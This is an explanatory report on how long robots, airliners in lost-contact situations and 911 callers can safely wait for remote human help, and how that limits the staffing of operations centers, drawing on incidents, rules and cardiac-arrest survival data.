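# What Robots, Airliners and 911 Callers Do While Waiting for Remote Help, and How It Limits Staffing

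## Why waiting time matters when one person helps many machines

Robotaxis, delivery robots and driverless trucks have nobody on board to control them, but they depend on people in a distant operations center for some decisions their software cannot make. An operator usually serves many machines in turn, so when two need help at once, one waits. Air traffic controllers and the people who answer 911, the US emergency number, have long worked in much the same way.

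Three requests that each wait one minute for a helper add the same workload, but the wait can be much more dangerous for one caller than for another. Pilots in cruise who call their controller and get no answer can keep flying the route and altitude they already have, then call again a minute later. A man who dials 911 about a kitchen fire can get his family out of the house before anyone picks up, though he could do much less if he were calling about a stroke. A delivery robot that has stopped between the rails of a railway crossing is in danger for the whole minute, because a train may come at any time. In Miami in January 2026, a train came after a robot had stood on a crossing for about 15 minutes, according to a witness's account in NDTV.

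### The terms

The supervised party is the aircraft crew, caller or robot that depends on the remote person. Its fallback behavior is what it does from the moment it needs help until help takes effect. The response deadline is the minimum time that this behavior stays acceptably safe in a given situation. Roboticists also use the term neglect time for how long a robot works acceptably before it needs attention. Neglect time is the starting point for fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can handle. The response deadline starts when the neglect time ends.

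For an automated vehicle, the usual fallback is a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for driverless cars, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Stopping does not lower the risk everywhere, because a machine can be stable and stopped in a dangerous place, like the robot on the crossing.

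Response time runs from when help is needed to when a human action takes effect. The queue wait, caused by operators being busy with others, is only part of it. In an invented example, a robot's alert takes 5 seconds to reach the center and then waits 60 seconds in the queue. The operator spends 20 seconds working out what the cameras show (the orientation time) and 5 seconds deciding, and the robot takes 10 seconds to carry out the instruction. The response time is 100 seconds, and hiring more operators could remove at most the 60 seconds of queue wait.

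Network latency is the time a signal spends in transit, and it is much shorter than response time. Public discussion often confuses the two. When Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, he asked for the "latency" from a vehicle's request until a human begins to interact with it, which is mostly response time. Several companies answered with transmission times. Only Waymo's letter describes the average time from request to advice, as "a matter of seconds", and none of the seven replies, including Aurora (2026), gives a worst case. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the replies and later correspondence, lists average one-way latencies from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Halving a latency of 150 milliseconds would shorten a one-minute wait by less than a tenth of a second. California's rules separate the two measures,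 requiring a manufacturer's safety case to describe response times under one item and average and maximum latencies under another.

Latency matters most in remote driving, where a distant person controls the machine's motion in real time. In remote assistance, the person gives advice or approval and the machine keeps control of its own motion. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software. Input that feeds perception or planning is assistance, and input that goes straight to the controllers or to the steering, throttle and brakes is driving, whatever equipment the operator uses. For example, turning a steering wheel to indicate that a dark patch on the road is a shadow is still assistance if the car treats this as information about the scene and steers itself.

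Most of the seven companies offer only remote assistance. Tesla is the clearest exception. According to its letter, operators may, as a last resort, take control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 meters in 300 milliseconds, a delay that a report from Markey's office cites as potentially dangerous for remote driving. The office found no research or federal standard that defines a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

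The distinction also affects staffing, because a remote driver can attend to nothing else until the maneuver is over, whereas an assistant can often answer and move on. But Shi and colleagues say the assistant must keep watching if the advice takes the vehicle outside the conditions its software was designed for, for example when the assistant tells it to proceed through an area where it had detected an object. The software's collision avoidance, they say, is no longer reliable there.

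### Two positions on staffing

A staffing ratio is the number of robots in service for each operator on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent if the whole fleet is on the road, and fewer if it is not.

One position sets this ratio by how busy the operators are. Its main quantity is utilization, the share of an operator's time that goes to handling requests. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, give a compact example from a laboratory where robot arms practice tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod. They timed how long one robot ran by itself and how long a person spent putting things right when it failed to reset its own workspace. They then estimated the utilization of one operator shared by *N* robots:

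utilization = *N* × (intervention time ÷ autonomous running time)

For a test-tube task the times were 42 and 1,365 seconds, so ten robots would take up 30.8% of one person's time. For the other three tasks, the share would be between 8.5% and 23.6%. Nobody ran ten robots together to check, and the paper warns that such averages set no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Even at these modest loads, if failures on the test-tube task came at random moments, around a quarter of them would happen while the operator was already busy with another robot.

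Waiting time hardly matters in that laboratory. An arm that cannot reset its workspace returns to its home position and stops collecting data, so an hour's delay loses an hour of data. Managing by utilization is sensible there, and companies also do it on public roads. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors its operators' utilization in real time and, when necessary, calls in more operators, moves sessions to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

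The other position keeps the workload calculation but also limits the ratio according to how long each supervised party stays safe unattended. Two fleets with the same utilization could then need different numbers of operators if one consists of laboratory arms and the other of vehicles that cross railways. Koopman (2026) argues similarly in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the safety of the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged in combination. In a workshop reported in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (2021), air traffic controllers reached a similar view while discussing how to keep drones clear of a low-flying ambulance helicopter. They concluded that if the human operator would not have time to react, the task must go to automation or to someone else.

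Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has turned the idea into a design requirement. It wrote to Markey that a truck should not become less safe if a remote specialist fails to respond for whatever reason, and that it should carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Where a company achieves this, the response deadline is so long that it no longer constrains staffing, and the company can staff by workload alone, though customers and other road users may still object to the delay. So the two positions lead to the same answer for any machine with a good enough fallback. They differ when the fallback is safe for only a limited time, and the practical disagreement is over how often that happens.

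All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate utilization, which makes even the workload half hard to check.

### Air traffic control as a model for remote vehicle centers

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, proposed a nationwide system for supporting driverless vehicles, based on lessons from air traffic control. Remote operators would help with higher-level tasks, such as planning a path or classifying an object, but would not normally drive, much as controllers issue clearances and leave the flying to pilots. In one version, local, regional and national centers would share the work, and oversight of each vehicle would pass from one center to the next as it traveled. A private firm under federal contract could run the system. If each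 company ran its own center instead, Hampshire and colleagues expected that the systems would be unable to communicate with one another and that more staff would be needed, since small centers pool their work less efficiently.

They also wanted remote people to help in emergencies, but accepted that one person called in at the last moment would be too slow, so they proposed asking several people early. Software in the car would estimate, 10 to 30 seconds ahead, the chance that the car will need help. If that chance passed a threshold, the car would contact the center, which would generate several ways the scene might develop and present them to operators in driving simulators. The car would receive the operators' responses as a small set and could use one immediately if the matching scene occurred. They had laboratory results on fast group responses, but acknowledged that they still had to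 scale up from simple, controlled problems to real roads.

The motivating case was the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's sensors first detected her 6 seconds before impact, but the software only determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. The 4.7 seconds in between, which remote help might have used, were effectively a response deadline set by the car's motion.

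For the staffing estimates in the same paper, Hampshire and colleagues instead applied standard queueing formulas to peak-hour traffic in large US metropolitan areas. They assumed that a tenth of vehicles are driverless, that each needs help once per 11,000 miles, and that each request occupies an operator for ten minutes. New York would need 103 operators if only one request in a thousand may arrive when every operator is busy, and 122 if requests also come in strong bursts, as they would when a fallen tree stops a line of cars.

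Buffalo shows how much depends on the waiting target. With the one-in-a-thousand target it needs 13 operators. If instead the requests that do have to wait should wait 20 seconds on average, it needs 35. The formula for the 20-second target takes the average number of operators busy at once, between four and five in Buffalo, and adds the handling time divided by the target wait, 600 ÷ 20 = 30. With 13 operators the same formula gives the unlucky few an average wait of roughly 70 seconds. (The paper also tabulates a target under which only 0.1% of waits exceed 60 seconds, but those figures repeat the 20-second ones in every city. They fit a base-10 logarithm where the formula calls for a natural one. The correct figure for Buffalo is about 74.)

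The choice of target wait can nearly triple the staff a small center needs, yet the paper does not base either target, 20 or 60 seconds, on what a car does while it waits. A wait of 70 seconds may be acceptable for a car parked at the curb, but 20 seconds is far too long for one in the position of the Tempe car. The workload position can include a limit on waiting, as it does here, but someone has to choose that limit, and it cannot be worked out from utilization.

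### Four questions about any wait

To choose it, one needs a description of the fallback behavior, and four questions cover most of what matters.

| | Airliner in cruise | 911 caller with a kitchen fire | Delivery robot on a railway crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps working? | The aircraft and its crew | The caller can see, move and talk | Perhaps the cameras and the radio, but not the wheels |
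| What danger grows with time? | Fuel runs down; traffic or weather ahead gets closer | Fire and smoke spread | A train approaches |
| Who on the spot can act? | The pilots | The caller, family, neighbors | A passer-by, if there is one |
| What ends the wait if no one answers? | The crew follows a procedure for lost contact | The caller leaves the house | Possibly nothing before the train |

What a machine can still do depends partly on what has failed. A car that cannot classify an object ahead still has working brakes and sensors, but a robot with a dead motor may be unable to act on advice even if its radio link works perfectly.

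Danger can grow steadily during a wait, appear suddenly, or not grow at all. A fire gets worse by the minute. For the robot on the crossing, nothing changes until a train comes, so a deadline based on the average of many harmless waits would be badly misleading. The laboratory arm in its home position becomes no more dangerous as it waits, so it has no safety deadline.

People at the scene can extend the deadline for help, but only if they know what to do and can do it. Pilots train for a controller not responding, but a pedestrian who comes across a stalled robot hasn't been trained for that situation and may not know whether the robot is safe to touch.

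Plans for remote help tend to assume that help comes, so it is easy to forget to ask how a wait ends if it doesn't. Some machines can end the wait themselves. Waymo states in its letter that its driving software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered, and the queue does little harm in those cases. Aurora's trucks are supposed to end the wait by getting off the freeway. A robot that stands still until someone answers can't end the wait itself, so its safety depends on where it is standing. On a wide sidewalk, it might be able to wait safely all afternoon.

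## What an airliner does when the controller is slow or silent

An airliner cannot stop and wait as a delivery robot can, but its pilots can fly and land it without a controller's help. When the controller is silent, they mainly lose separation (enough distance between aircraft) and an order for using the runway.

### Flying on without an answer

A crew that gets no reply keeps to its last clearance, which is a controller's permission to fly a certain route at a certain altitude as far as a stated point, the clearance limit. If calling again does not help, the pilots call their previous controller or try an emergency frequency that many facilities monitor.

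When two-way radio contact fails, US crews follow section 91.185 of the federal aviation rules, set out in eCFR's *IFR operations*. (IFR stands for instrument flight rules, under which airliners normally fly.) Pilots who are in or reach clear weather continue by sight and land as soon as practicable. In cloud, they keep to the route in their last clearance. If a controller was giving them compass headings toward a point, they fly straight to that point. Without an assigned route, they take the one the controller told them to expect or, failing that, the one in their flight plan. On each stretch they fly at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for instrument flight, and any the controller told them to expect.

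In an invented example, a flight leaves at 14:10 with a filed flying time of 70 minutes. A controller is steering it toward a point called Alder at 9,000 feet and has told the crew to expect 11,000 feet after that. The clearance limit is Drake, where the approach to the destination begins. When the radios fail in cloud, the crew flies straight to Alder and then follows the assigned route.

| Stretch | Assigned (feet) | Minimum (feet) | Told to expect (feet) | Crew flies at (feet) |
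|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Alder | 9,000 | 4,000 | none | 9,000 |
| Alder to Birch | 9,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Birch to Cedar, over mountains | 9,000 | 13,000 | 11,000 | 13,000 |
| Cedar to Drake | 9,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The flight reaches Drake at 15:12. Its arrival time, based on the filed time, is 15:20, so the crew circles for eight minutes before descending. If the controller had told them to expect further clearance at 15:30, they would circle until then.

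Circling for eight minutes without radio contact keeps the aircraft predictable. Controllers assume that a silent aircraft is following section 91.185, according to *Section 4. Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, part of a manual from the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control. They can therefore work out where it will be and move other aircraft out of its way. This works only while controllers can still see and talk to the other aircraft. If the failure is at their end, many aircraft lose contact at once and nobody is clearing a path for any of them.

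The FAA also accepts that no set of rules can cover every radio failure. Angle of Attack's *6-4-1. Two-way Radio Communications Failure* reprints the FAA's guidance that pilots should use good judgment where the rules do not fit. The pilot decides whether the failure is an emergency and, if it is, may depart from the rules as far as necessary.

### Collision avoidance and fuel

Two aircraft following their last clearances can still converge, so airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses signals from other aircraft's transponders to detect whether one is coming too close. If one is, TCAS issues an order, called a resolution advisory, to climb, descend or level off. Pilots may have only seconds to act, so the wording matters. Version 7.1 replaced "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" with "Level-Off, Level-Off" to make it clearer that the pilot must climb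 or descend less steeply, according to the FAA's introduction to the system.

According to a table in *TM 1-1510-225-10*, a US Army aircraft manual, TCAS issues these orders 15 seconds before the closest approach when the aircraft is between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, and 35 seconds before it above 20,000 feet. That leaves little time to consult a controller, and crews are not supposed to. US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that hesitates because of its clearance could lose much of the protection. TCAS works independently of controllers, so it can replace a silent one in the last half minute.

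Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS stops issuing all resolution advisories, which are its instructions to pilots for avoiding other aircraft, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS II RA at Very Low Altitude*. The cutoff is meant to keep aircraft from hitting terrain while avoiding each other, according to the bulletin *Low level events* (2016). TCAS also cannot protect an aircraft from a maintenance truck on the runway.

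Fuel also limits how long an airliner can wait, but that limit takes longer to reach. Suppose an airliner arrives over its destination with 3,000 kilograms of fuel and burns 2,400 kilograms an hour while circling. It can circle for 20 minutes before it must divert, even though its tanks would last 75. The crew needs 1,000 kilograms to reach another airport and wants to land there with 1,200 kilograms, half an hour's worth, in reserve, which leaves 800 kilograms for circling.

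An airline can load more fuel if it expects a wait, but a delay that crews learn about only in the air is harder to handle. *Australia's airspace management critically deficient*, a paper by AFAP, an Australian pilots' union, lists such delays among the risks of short-notice controller shortages.

### Three interruptions in the United States

Shortly after midnight on March 23, 2011, the only controller in the tower at Washington National fell asleep on his fourth night shift in a row. Fuel came up during the silence that followed. RecallCheck's *Aviation Event #5753* reproduces the National Transportation Safety Board's report. At 00:04, a radar controller at a regional facility told American Airlines flight 1012 to contact the tower. A minute later, the crew called back to say they had heard nothing. The radar controller couldn't reach the tower by phone, and the crew tried the tower's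 frequency again and then the emergency frequency. The crew broke off the approach and climbed, and the radar controller directed them around for another try.

At 00:10, the pilot said they had "a little bit more gas" and would wait before diverting. The radar controller remembered an earlier case in which a tower controller was locked out and aircraft landed as they would at an airport without a tower. The crew decided to do the same, announced their position on the tower frequency and had landed by 00:18. A United flight also landed this way and was off the runway at 00:26. The tower answered two minutes later, after about 24 minutes of silence.

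Nobody was hurt, but the response was improvised. The radar facility's supervisor had no training for losing contact with a major tower, and described his controller as working in "sketchy, uncharted territory." He thought they could have held the American flight instead, and that it would then probably have diverted within 10 minutes. Both airlines had procedures for landing at airports without a working tower, but neither listed Washington National as approved for such landings. FlightGlobal reported that at least one of the airlines denied breaking its own rules. Afterwards the airport's managers put a second person on the night shift and arranged contact checks with the radar facility every half hour.

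Both crews in 2011 still had a radar controller who could see them and talk to them. But on April 28, 2025, the controllers in Philadelphia who guide Newark's traffic lost radar and radio for about 90 seconds, long enough for an aircraft flying at 250 knots to cover about 6 nautical miles. Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025) reports that an FAA official told senators a main data line had gone down and the backup had failed to take over.

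No aircraft collided, but the effects on traffic lasted far longer than the outage. The FAA slowed traffic, several controllers took trauma leave, and airlines canceled or delayed hundreds of flights over the next two weeks, according to PBS's *Air traffic controllers briefly lose radar access again at Newark airport* (2025). A second 90-second outage came at 3:55 a.m. on May 9. A controller told a FedEx crew that the screens had gone black and handed them off, according to Muntean's *Air traffic controllers lose radar and radio contact with planes approaching*. On May 20, the FAA (2025) limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour until the end of daily runway construction, and to 34 of each after that, citing the construction, short staffing and equipment failures.

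Burbank's airport, near Los Angeles, had no tower controllers from about 4:15 to 10 p.m. on October 6, 2025, during a federal government shutdown. A radar facility in San Diego took charge of the surrounding airspace and sequenced arrivals and departures. AVweb's *Burbank Tower Unstaffed Amid Shutdown* describes how pilots on and near the runways announced their movements on a shared frequency. They also coordinated their taxiing among themselves. Pilots already know this routine because many US airports have no tower. The airport stayed open without an accident. Pasadena Now reported about a dozen cancellations and an average delay of 151 minutes for flights bound for Burbank.

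### Crews that separate themselves

Australia has gone without controllers much more often. When Airservices Australia, the government-owned company that manages most of the country's air traffic, cannot staff a block of airspace, it uses a procedure called traffic information broadcasts by aircraft (TIBA). Crews announce their position, altitude and intentions on a set frequency, listen to other crews' broadcasts and keep their aircraft apart themselves. IFALPA's *Operations in Australian Traffic Information Broadcasts by Aircraft (TIBA) Airspace* (2024), a bulletin written by Australian pilots, reports about 250 activations in 2022 and 90 in the first half of 2023.

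The procedure also limits traffic. Crews need permission to enter the airspace and must keep their transponder and TCAS on if they have them. Under one notice from February 2024, which covered three 45-minute periods, clearances were available only to southbound departures from Brisbane and the Gold Coast. Emergency and medical flights could ask for other routes, and all other flights had to go around the airspace.

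The pilots' bulletin describes such airspace as having no air traffic control communication or surveillance. An official answer to the Parliament of Australia describes a controller who still monitors it and gives pilots information and alerts where needed. Even in the second account, nobody gives crews clearances that keep their aircraft apart.

In April 2023, the air force had too few controllers at Darwin, so each night from 21:30 to 05:30 there was no air traffic control below 8,500 feet around the airport. AeroXplorer's *Collision Risks as Australia Struggle With Airport Staff Shortages* puts the traffic at over a dozen flights a night. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Separation event involving Boeing 737, VH-VXH, and Airbus A320, VH-VGV, near Darwin* (2023) reconstructs one encounter. Just after midnight, a Qantas 737 took off toward an arriving Jetstar A320. Three minutes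 later, with the aircraft 26 nautical miles apart and converging, the Qantas captain called the Jetstar crew directly and offered to level off at 7,000 feet. The Jetstar crew could see the 737 on their TCAS display and told the Qantas crew to keep climbing. A controller responsible for the airspace above then suggested a left turn. At their closest, the aircraft were 10.6 miles apart horizontally and 4,500 feet apart vertically.

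That was enough separation even by the standards for controlled airspace, and the bureau thought the aircraft would probably have had enough without the turn. Both crews reported a higher workload. The bureau closed the case but noted that risk could increase when airspace near an airport goes uncontrolled for part of the day.

Self-separation worked less well at Ballina, a coastal airport in New South Wales where pilots also broadcast their positions. A Boeing 737 and a Caravan, a small turboprop, came within about 0.9 miles and 700 feet of each other, and the jet's crew had to break off their approach. The Caravan pilot thought the jet would land behind him in the same direction, but it was heading for the opposite end of the runway. A controller had told him about the jet but not which way it would land, and he hadn't asked, the ATSB found. Both aircraft had working radios and were receiving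 traffic information, yet his wrong assumption still brought them close. A controller directing both aircraft might have caught it.

In AFAP's 2023 member survey, 44% of respondents said they found a tower closed during its published hours at least monthly, and 15% reported a problem with nearby traffic or separation in the previous six months. The union was campaigning for more controllers, so these figures are weak evidence of how often aircraft got too close to each other. Still, Qantas avoided uncontrolled airspace "for safety reasons" unless it had no other option, according to South China Morning Post's *In Australia, planes left to land, take-off on their own*. Australian Aviation (2023) reported that Virgin had a similar policy.

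### Where the deadline gets short

The Darwin encounter gives a rough idea of how long crews on crossing paths can wait for a controller to respond. The distance between the aircraft fell from about 26 to about 20 miles in 38 seconds. At that rate, they would close the full 26 miles in less than three minutes, so a crew that spent two minutes calling a silent controller would have less than a minute to arrange something with the other aircraft. The same two-minute delay would hardly matter to a crew in cruise with no other aircraft nearby.

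Crews have even less time on the final approach. An airliner typically descends at around 700 feet a minute, so it passes the 1,000-foot TCAS cutoff about 85 seconds before touchdown. A silence as long as Newark's would last all of those 85 seconds. The crew can still break off the landing, as the American crew did at Washington, but this burns fuel and puts the aircraft back among the traffic behind it. A crew that has used up its 20 minutes of circling may not be able to do it twice.

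A shared runway adds a danger that pilots may not see in time. At Washington, radar contact with the American flight ended just before it landed. The radar controller assumed that it had left the runway because he heard the pilot discussing gates with maintenance staff. He was right, and the two landings were about eight minutes apart. At 28 arrivals an hour, landings would be about two minutes apart, and he would have to make that assumption correctly for each one.

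Heavier traffic also creates more pairs of aircraft that could collide. Two aircraft form one pair, and twelve form 66. A controller at Washington National was handling twelve just before the midair collision there in January 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most pairs will never come near each other, but crews coordinating by radio have to work out which ones will, and they share one frequency on which only one person can talk at a time.

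Most of the well-documented silences happened when traffic was light, partly because light traffic helps cause them. Managers leave one person on duty at night because there is little to do, and having little to do makes that person sleepy. When a controller responsible for flights to and from Cairns fell asleep on a night shift, investigators found that the low workload had contributed, the South China Morning Post reported. No accident followed there either, but because most of these cases happened on quiet nights, they are weak evidence of what the same silence would do on a busy afternoon.

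### Keeping aircraft on the ground

On busy days, controllers avoid overload by reducing the number of aircraft that come to them. Airservices Australia's *Australian Aviation Network Overview* (2026) describes how this works at the country's four largest airports. Planners compare the number of flights due with the number the airport can take, then hold aircraft at their departure airports so that they spend less time circling at their destination.

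For example, if 40 flights an hour are due at an airport that can land only 30, after two hours 20 are still waiting to land, and the last of them must wait 40 minutes. That is twice as long as the airliner in the fuel example can circle. If the aircraft instead waits at the gate with its engines off, it burns almost no fuel, so the response deadline is no longer a safety matter. Delays at Burbank could average 151 minutes only because the FAA held flights on the ground in other cities.

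Keeping flights safe in this way delays passengers and airlines. On June 22, 2025, a staff shortage in Sydney's tower caused 21 hours of ground delay and 14 canceled arrivals, even though the tower employed its full complement of controllers, according to Airservices Australia's *Australian Aviation Network Overview* (2025). Across the country, reductions in published air traffic services fell by 86% in the year to June 2026, but disruption continued in Sydney. Sharp (2026) then assured the public in *Statement from Airservices Australia CEO Rob Sharp* that short staffing does not compromise safety, because Airservices reduces traffic when it happens. A month later, another shortage disrupted the airport while several recent near misses were under investigation, according to Reuters' *Sydney Airport flights disrupted due to air traffic controller shortage* (2026). The timing is a reason not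 to treat the assurance as settled, although it does not show that staffing caused the near misses.

Holding flights on the ground does not help those already in the air when controllers go silent. The outage at Newark ended before the FAA could slow traffic. Crews in the air had to rely on their last clearances, TCAS and the distance controllers had already put between aircraft. Limiting hourly flights in advance does help, because aircraft that start farther apart take longer to get dangerously close to each other.

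## What a 911 caller can do before anyone answers

Someone waiting for 911 to answer has a phone and whatever they know, while pilots who lose contact with their controller have instruments, training and a published procedure. Some callers can do nearly everything that matters before anyone picks up and others can do almost nothing, so the answers to the four questions about a wait depend on the caller.

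### Who can act

A family can leave a burning house, and people who hear gunfire can often find shelter. A hiker with a broken ankle is in pain, but an extra minute on hold probably makes no difference. Someone whose friend is bleeding heavily may have to press on the wound or shout for a neighbor. Pat O'Neill of Stop the Bleed, a US Defense Department program that trains the public, says in Type Investigations' *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency* (2026) that even the best-staffed ambulance service cannot arrive in time in many of the most severe cases.

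A person who is alone and collapsing has the fewest options. In April 2021, Christina Lackmann called triple zero, Australia's equivalent of 911, because she felt dizzy and numb and could not get off the floor of her Melbourne apartment. She waited more than seven hours for an ambulance and died alone of a caffeine overdose, according to The Nightly's *‘Unacceptable’ delays blamed in death of Melbourne woman after triple-zero call*. A coroner found that she would probably have survived with earlier treatment. Most of her wait came after someone had taken her call, so it would not count as answering time.

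Other callers can do some things but not others. A small child may be able to dial but not give an address. A driver pinned in a wreck can talk but not leave, and someone hiding from an intruder may be able to keep the line open but not speak. *Factors affecting communication time in an emergency medical communication centers* cites evidence that a language barrier adds 33% to the time it takes to dispatch a basic life support team. For most of these callers, the wait can end safely only if a call-taker answers or somebody else turns up.

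### Sixteen minutes in the queue

Callers can also lose the ability to act while they wait. Nick Panagiotopoulos, 47, called triple zero from his home in Melbourne on October 16, 2021. A blocked artery was causing a heart attack, but he was awake and could talk. About four minutes later, he probably went into cardiac arrest, meaning his heart stopped pumping and he lost consciousness. He then needed cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mainly chest compressions to keep some blood moving.

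In Australia, an agent at the phone company Telstra answers first, asks which service the caller needs and stays on the line until that service picks up. The agent cannot send an ambulance or give first aid advice. In *Inquest into the Death of Nick Panagiotopoulos*, the coroner, Fitzgerald (2026), reconstructed one such wait from recordings and call logs.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:34:26 | The Telstra agent, who answered within 8 seconds, tries to reach an ambulance call-taker |
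| 12:38:26 | The call disconnects, probably because of the cardiac arrest |
| 12:39:07 | A call by his daughter, who is in a car with his wife, joins the queue |
| About 12:40 | His wife gets home and finds him unresponsive |
| 12:45:51 | Someone on the daughter's call reports that CPR has begun |
| 12:50:31 | An ambulance call-taker answers a later call, made by a relative |
| 12:51:54 | A dispatcher sends the first ambulance |
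| 12:53:23 | The call-taker gives the first CPR instructions |
| 12:55 | Ambulance and fire crews arrive |

About 16 of the 21 minutes between the first request and the crews' arrival were spent waiting in the queue. Nicholas Cox, a cardiologist who gave evidence, estimated that Panagiotopoulos would have had an over 90% chance of survival if crews had arrived before the cardiac arrest. By the time they came, Panagiotopoulos was in asystole, which a defibrillator cannot correct. In Victoria, 0.3% of patients in asystole survive.

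The people around Panagiotopoulos were more capable than most. One neighbor was a former health practitioner, and another, a nurse, later took over the compressions. But the first neighbor initially thought Panagiotopoulos was breathing, and the recordings contain conflicting reports about whether he was. Fitzgerald concluded that they had probably seen agonal breathing, a disturbed pattern that can continue after the heart has stopped. As a result, CPR began six or seven minutes after the cardiac arrest, although his wife had reached him within about two.

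The coroner found that a call-taker would have recognized the cardiac arrest and told her to start CPR. By this account, the delay did harm by holding up the ambulance and by leaving people who were ready to help without instructions. The coroner concluded that the death could have been prevented.

### How survival falls with delay

CARES (2026), a US registry of cardiac arrests outside hospitals, covers 140,144 resuscitation attempts in 2025. Of these patients, 10.5% survived to leave the hospital. The survival rate was 16.1% when a bystander saw the collapse and 4.3% when nobody saw it, which was the case for about half of all patients.

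*Association Between Delays in Time to Bystander CPR and Survival* (2023) analyzed 78,048 Americans who collapsed in front of someone and received CPR from a member of the public. The odds of survival were 9% lower for patients who got CPR at two to three minutes, and 27% lower at four to five, than for those who got it within a minute. This means that if 20 in 100 patients would survive with CPR in the first minute, about 15 would survive with CPR at four to five minutes.

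In another analysis, of 198,869 witnessed arrests, patients who got bystander CPR within two minutes had an 81% greater chance of survival than patients who got none, according to the American Heart Association's *Starting bystander CPR within 10 minutes of cardiac arrest may improve survival* (2024). The advantage shrank to 19% for those who waited up to 10 minutes, and after that it disappeared. The two analyses cover US cases from nearly the same years, so they may well share many patients.

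*Improving Utstein accuracy* compared the 911 recordings for 797 cardiac arrests with the ambulance crews' written reports. The recordings showed bystander CPR in 74.8% of the arrests, but the reports mentioned it in only 57.0%. If registries also miss bystander CPR, some of their "no CPR" patients did receive it, and the measured benefit of CPR is probably too small.

According to these figures, no period of waiting is safe. By the definition used for robots and aircraft, the response deadline for a cardiac arrest is zero unless someone on the spot starts compressions, which extend the deadline by a varying amount. Cox told the inquest that many patients had survived after 30 to 40 minutes of CPR before a defibrillator was used.

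### When people need an answer before they can help

Many bystanders do not start CPR on their own. Even when someone saw the collapse, only 50.6% of patients in the CARES records for 2025 received bystander CPR. Most adult cardiac arrests happen at home, where the bystander is likely to be a relative. In France, family members made up 69.2% of bystanders in 89,861 cases and started CPR less often than other bystanders, according to *The association between the type of bystander and survival*.

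Telephone instructions help close this gap, but they take time. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* examined emergency calls about cardiac arrests that a dispatcher could have recognized. The median time from receiving the call was 113 seconds until the dispatcher recognized the arrest, 201 seconds until CPR instructions began and 240 seconds until the first compression under instruction. The association's minimum standard is recognition within 90 seconds.

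At a center that normally answers within seconds, faster answering can therefore save only a small part of those four minutes. Faster recognition could save more, much as a shorter orientation time could for a robot's operator. In Melbourne, faster answering could have saved more, because the wait in the queue was 16 minutes and the instructions came less than three minutes after the call was answered.

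Phone instructions don't always lead to CPR, either. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* cites research in which up to a third of bystanders did not perform CPR even with phone guidance. Callers performed compressions under instruction in 61% of the Swedish cases where the dispatcher recognized the arrest and could offer guidance.

It is less clear how much guidance improves compressions that a caller would have given anyway. Cox testified that an untrained person does better with guidance, because the speed and position of the compressions matter. But *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* found no evidence that the benefit of bystander CPR depended on whether a dispatcher had given instructions. Call-takers may help more by getting hesitant people to start than by improving how compressions are done.

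The instructions may not have to come from a person. Researchers tested ChatCPR, an AI system that coaches bystanders, against the dispatchers in 12 recorded 911 calls. The dispatchers covered 85% of the basic steps and 63% of the advanced ones, while ChatCPR covered 100% and 99%, according to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*. The callers never heard ChatCPR, so the test compared the instructions, not how well people would have performed compressions. Still, a system like this could start coaching while a caller waits in the queue, which the Telstra agents could not do.

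### Answering delay and travel delay

Most large studies of delay are about ambulance response time. *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention* (Goto, Funada and Goto, 2018) analyzed 553,426 cardiac arrests in a Japanese registry. Each extra minute of response time was associated with 11% lower odds of being alive a month later without severe brain damage. At that rate, five extra minutes would mean about 44% lower odds. The relationship also depended on what bystanders did, which is direct evidence that behavior during a wait changes how much harm the wait does.

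*Ambulance response times and 30-day mortality* found no association between response time and death within 30 days among emergency patients in Copenhagen, after adjustment for age, illness and symptoms. Cardiac arrest was the exception, with 84.1% of patients dying when the ambulance took less than 6.4 minutes and 87.7% when it took 8.6 to 11.8 minutes. *Prehospital time and mortality* (Mills et al., 2019) also found no overall relation between mortality and the time from dispatch to hospital, which was mostly under 80 minutes.

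These results are partly reassuring, since many patients can evidently wait. But dispatchers try to send the fastest help to the sickest people, who are also the most likely to die, and this can hide how delay harms some of them.

There is less evidence on answering delay alone. The closest large study is probably *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, which looked at the time between collapse and the emergency call in 19,081 witnessed arrests. During that time, as in a queue, no ambulance is on its way and nobody is giving instructions. Bystander CPR raised the share of patients who survived in good neurological condition by about 12 percentage points when the call came after one minute, and by about 4 points when it came after more than five. CPR was just as effective in relative terms, but fewer patients could still be saved.

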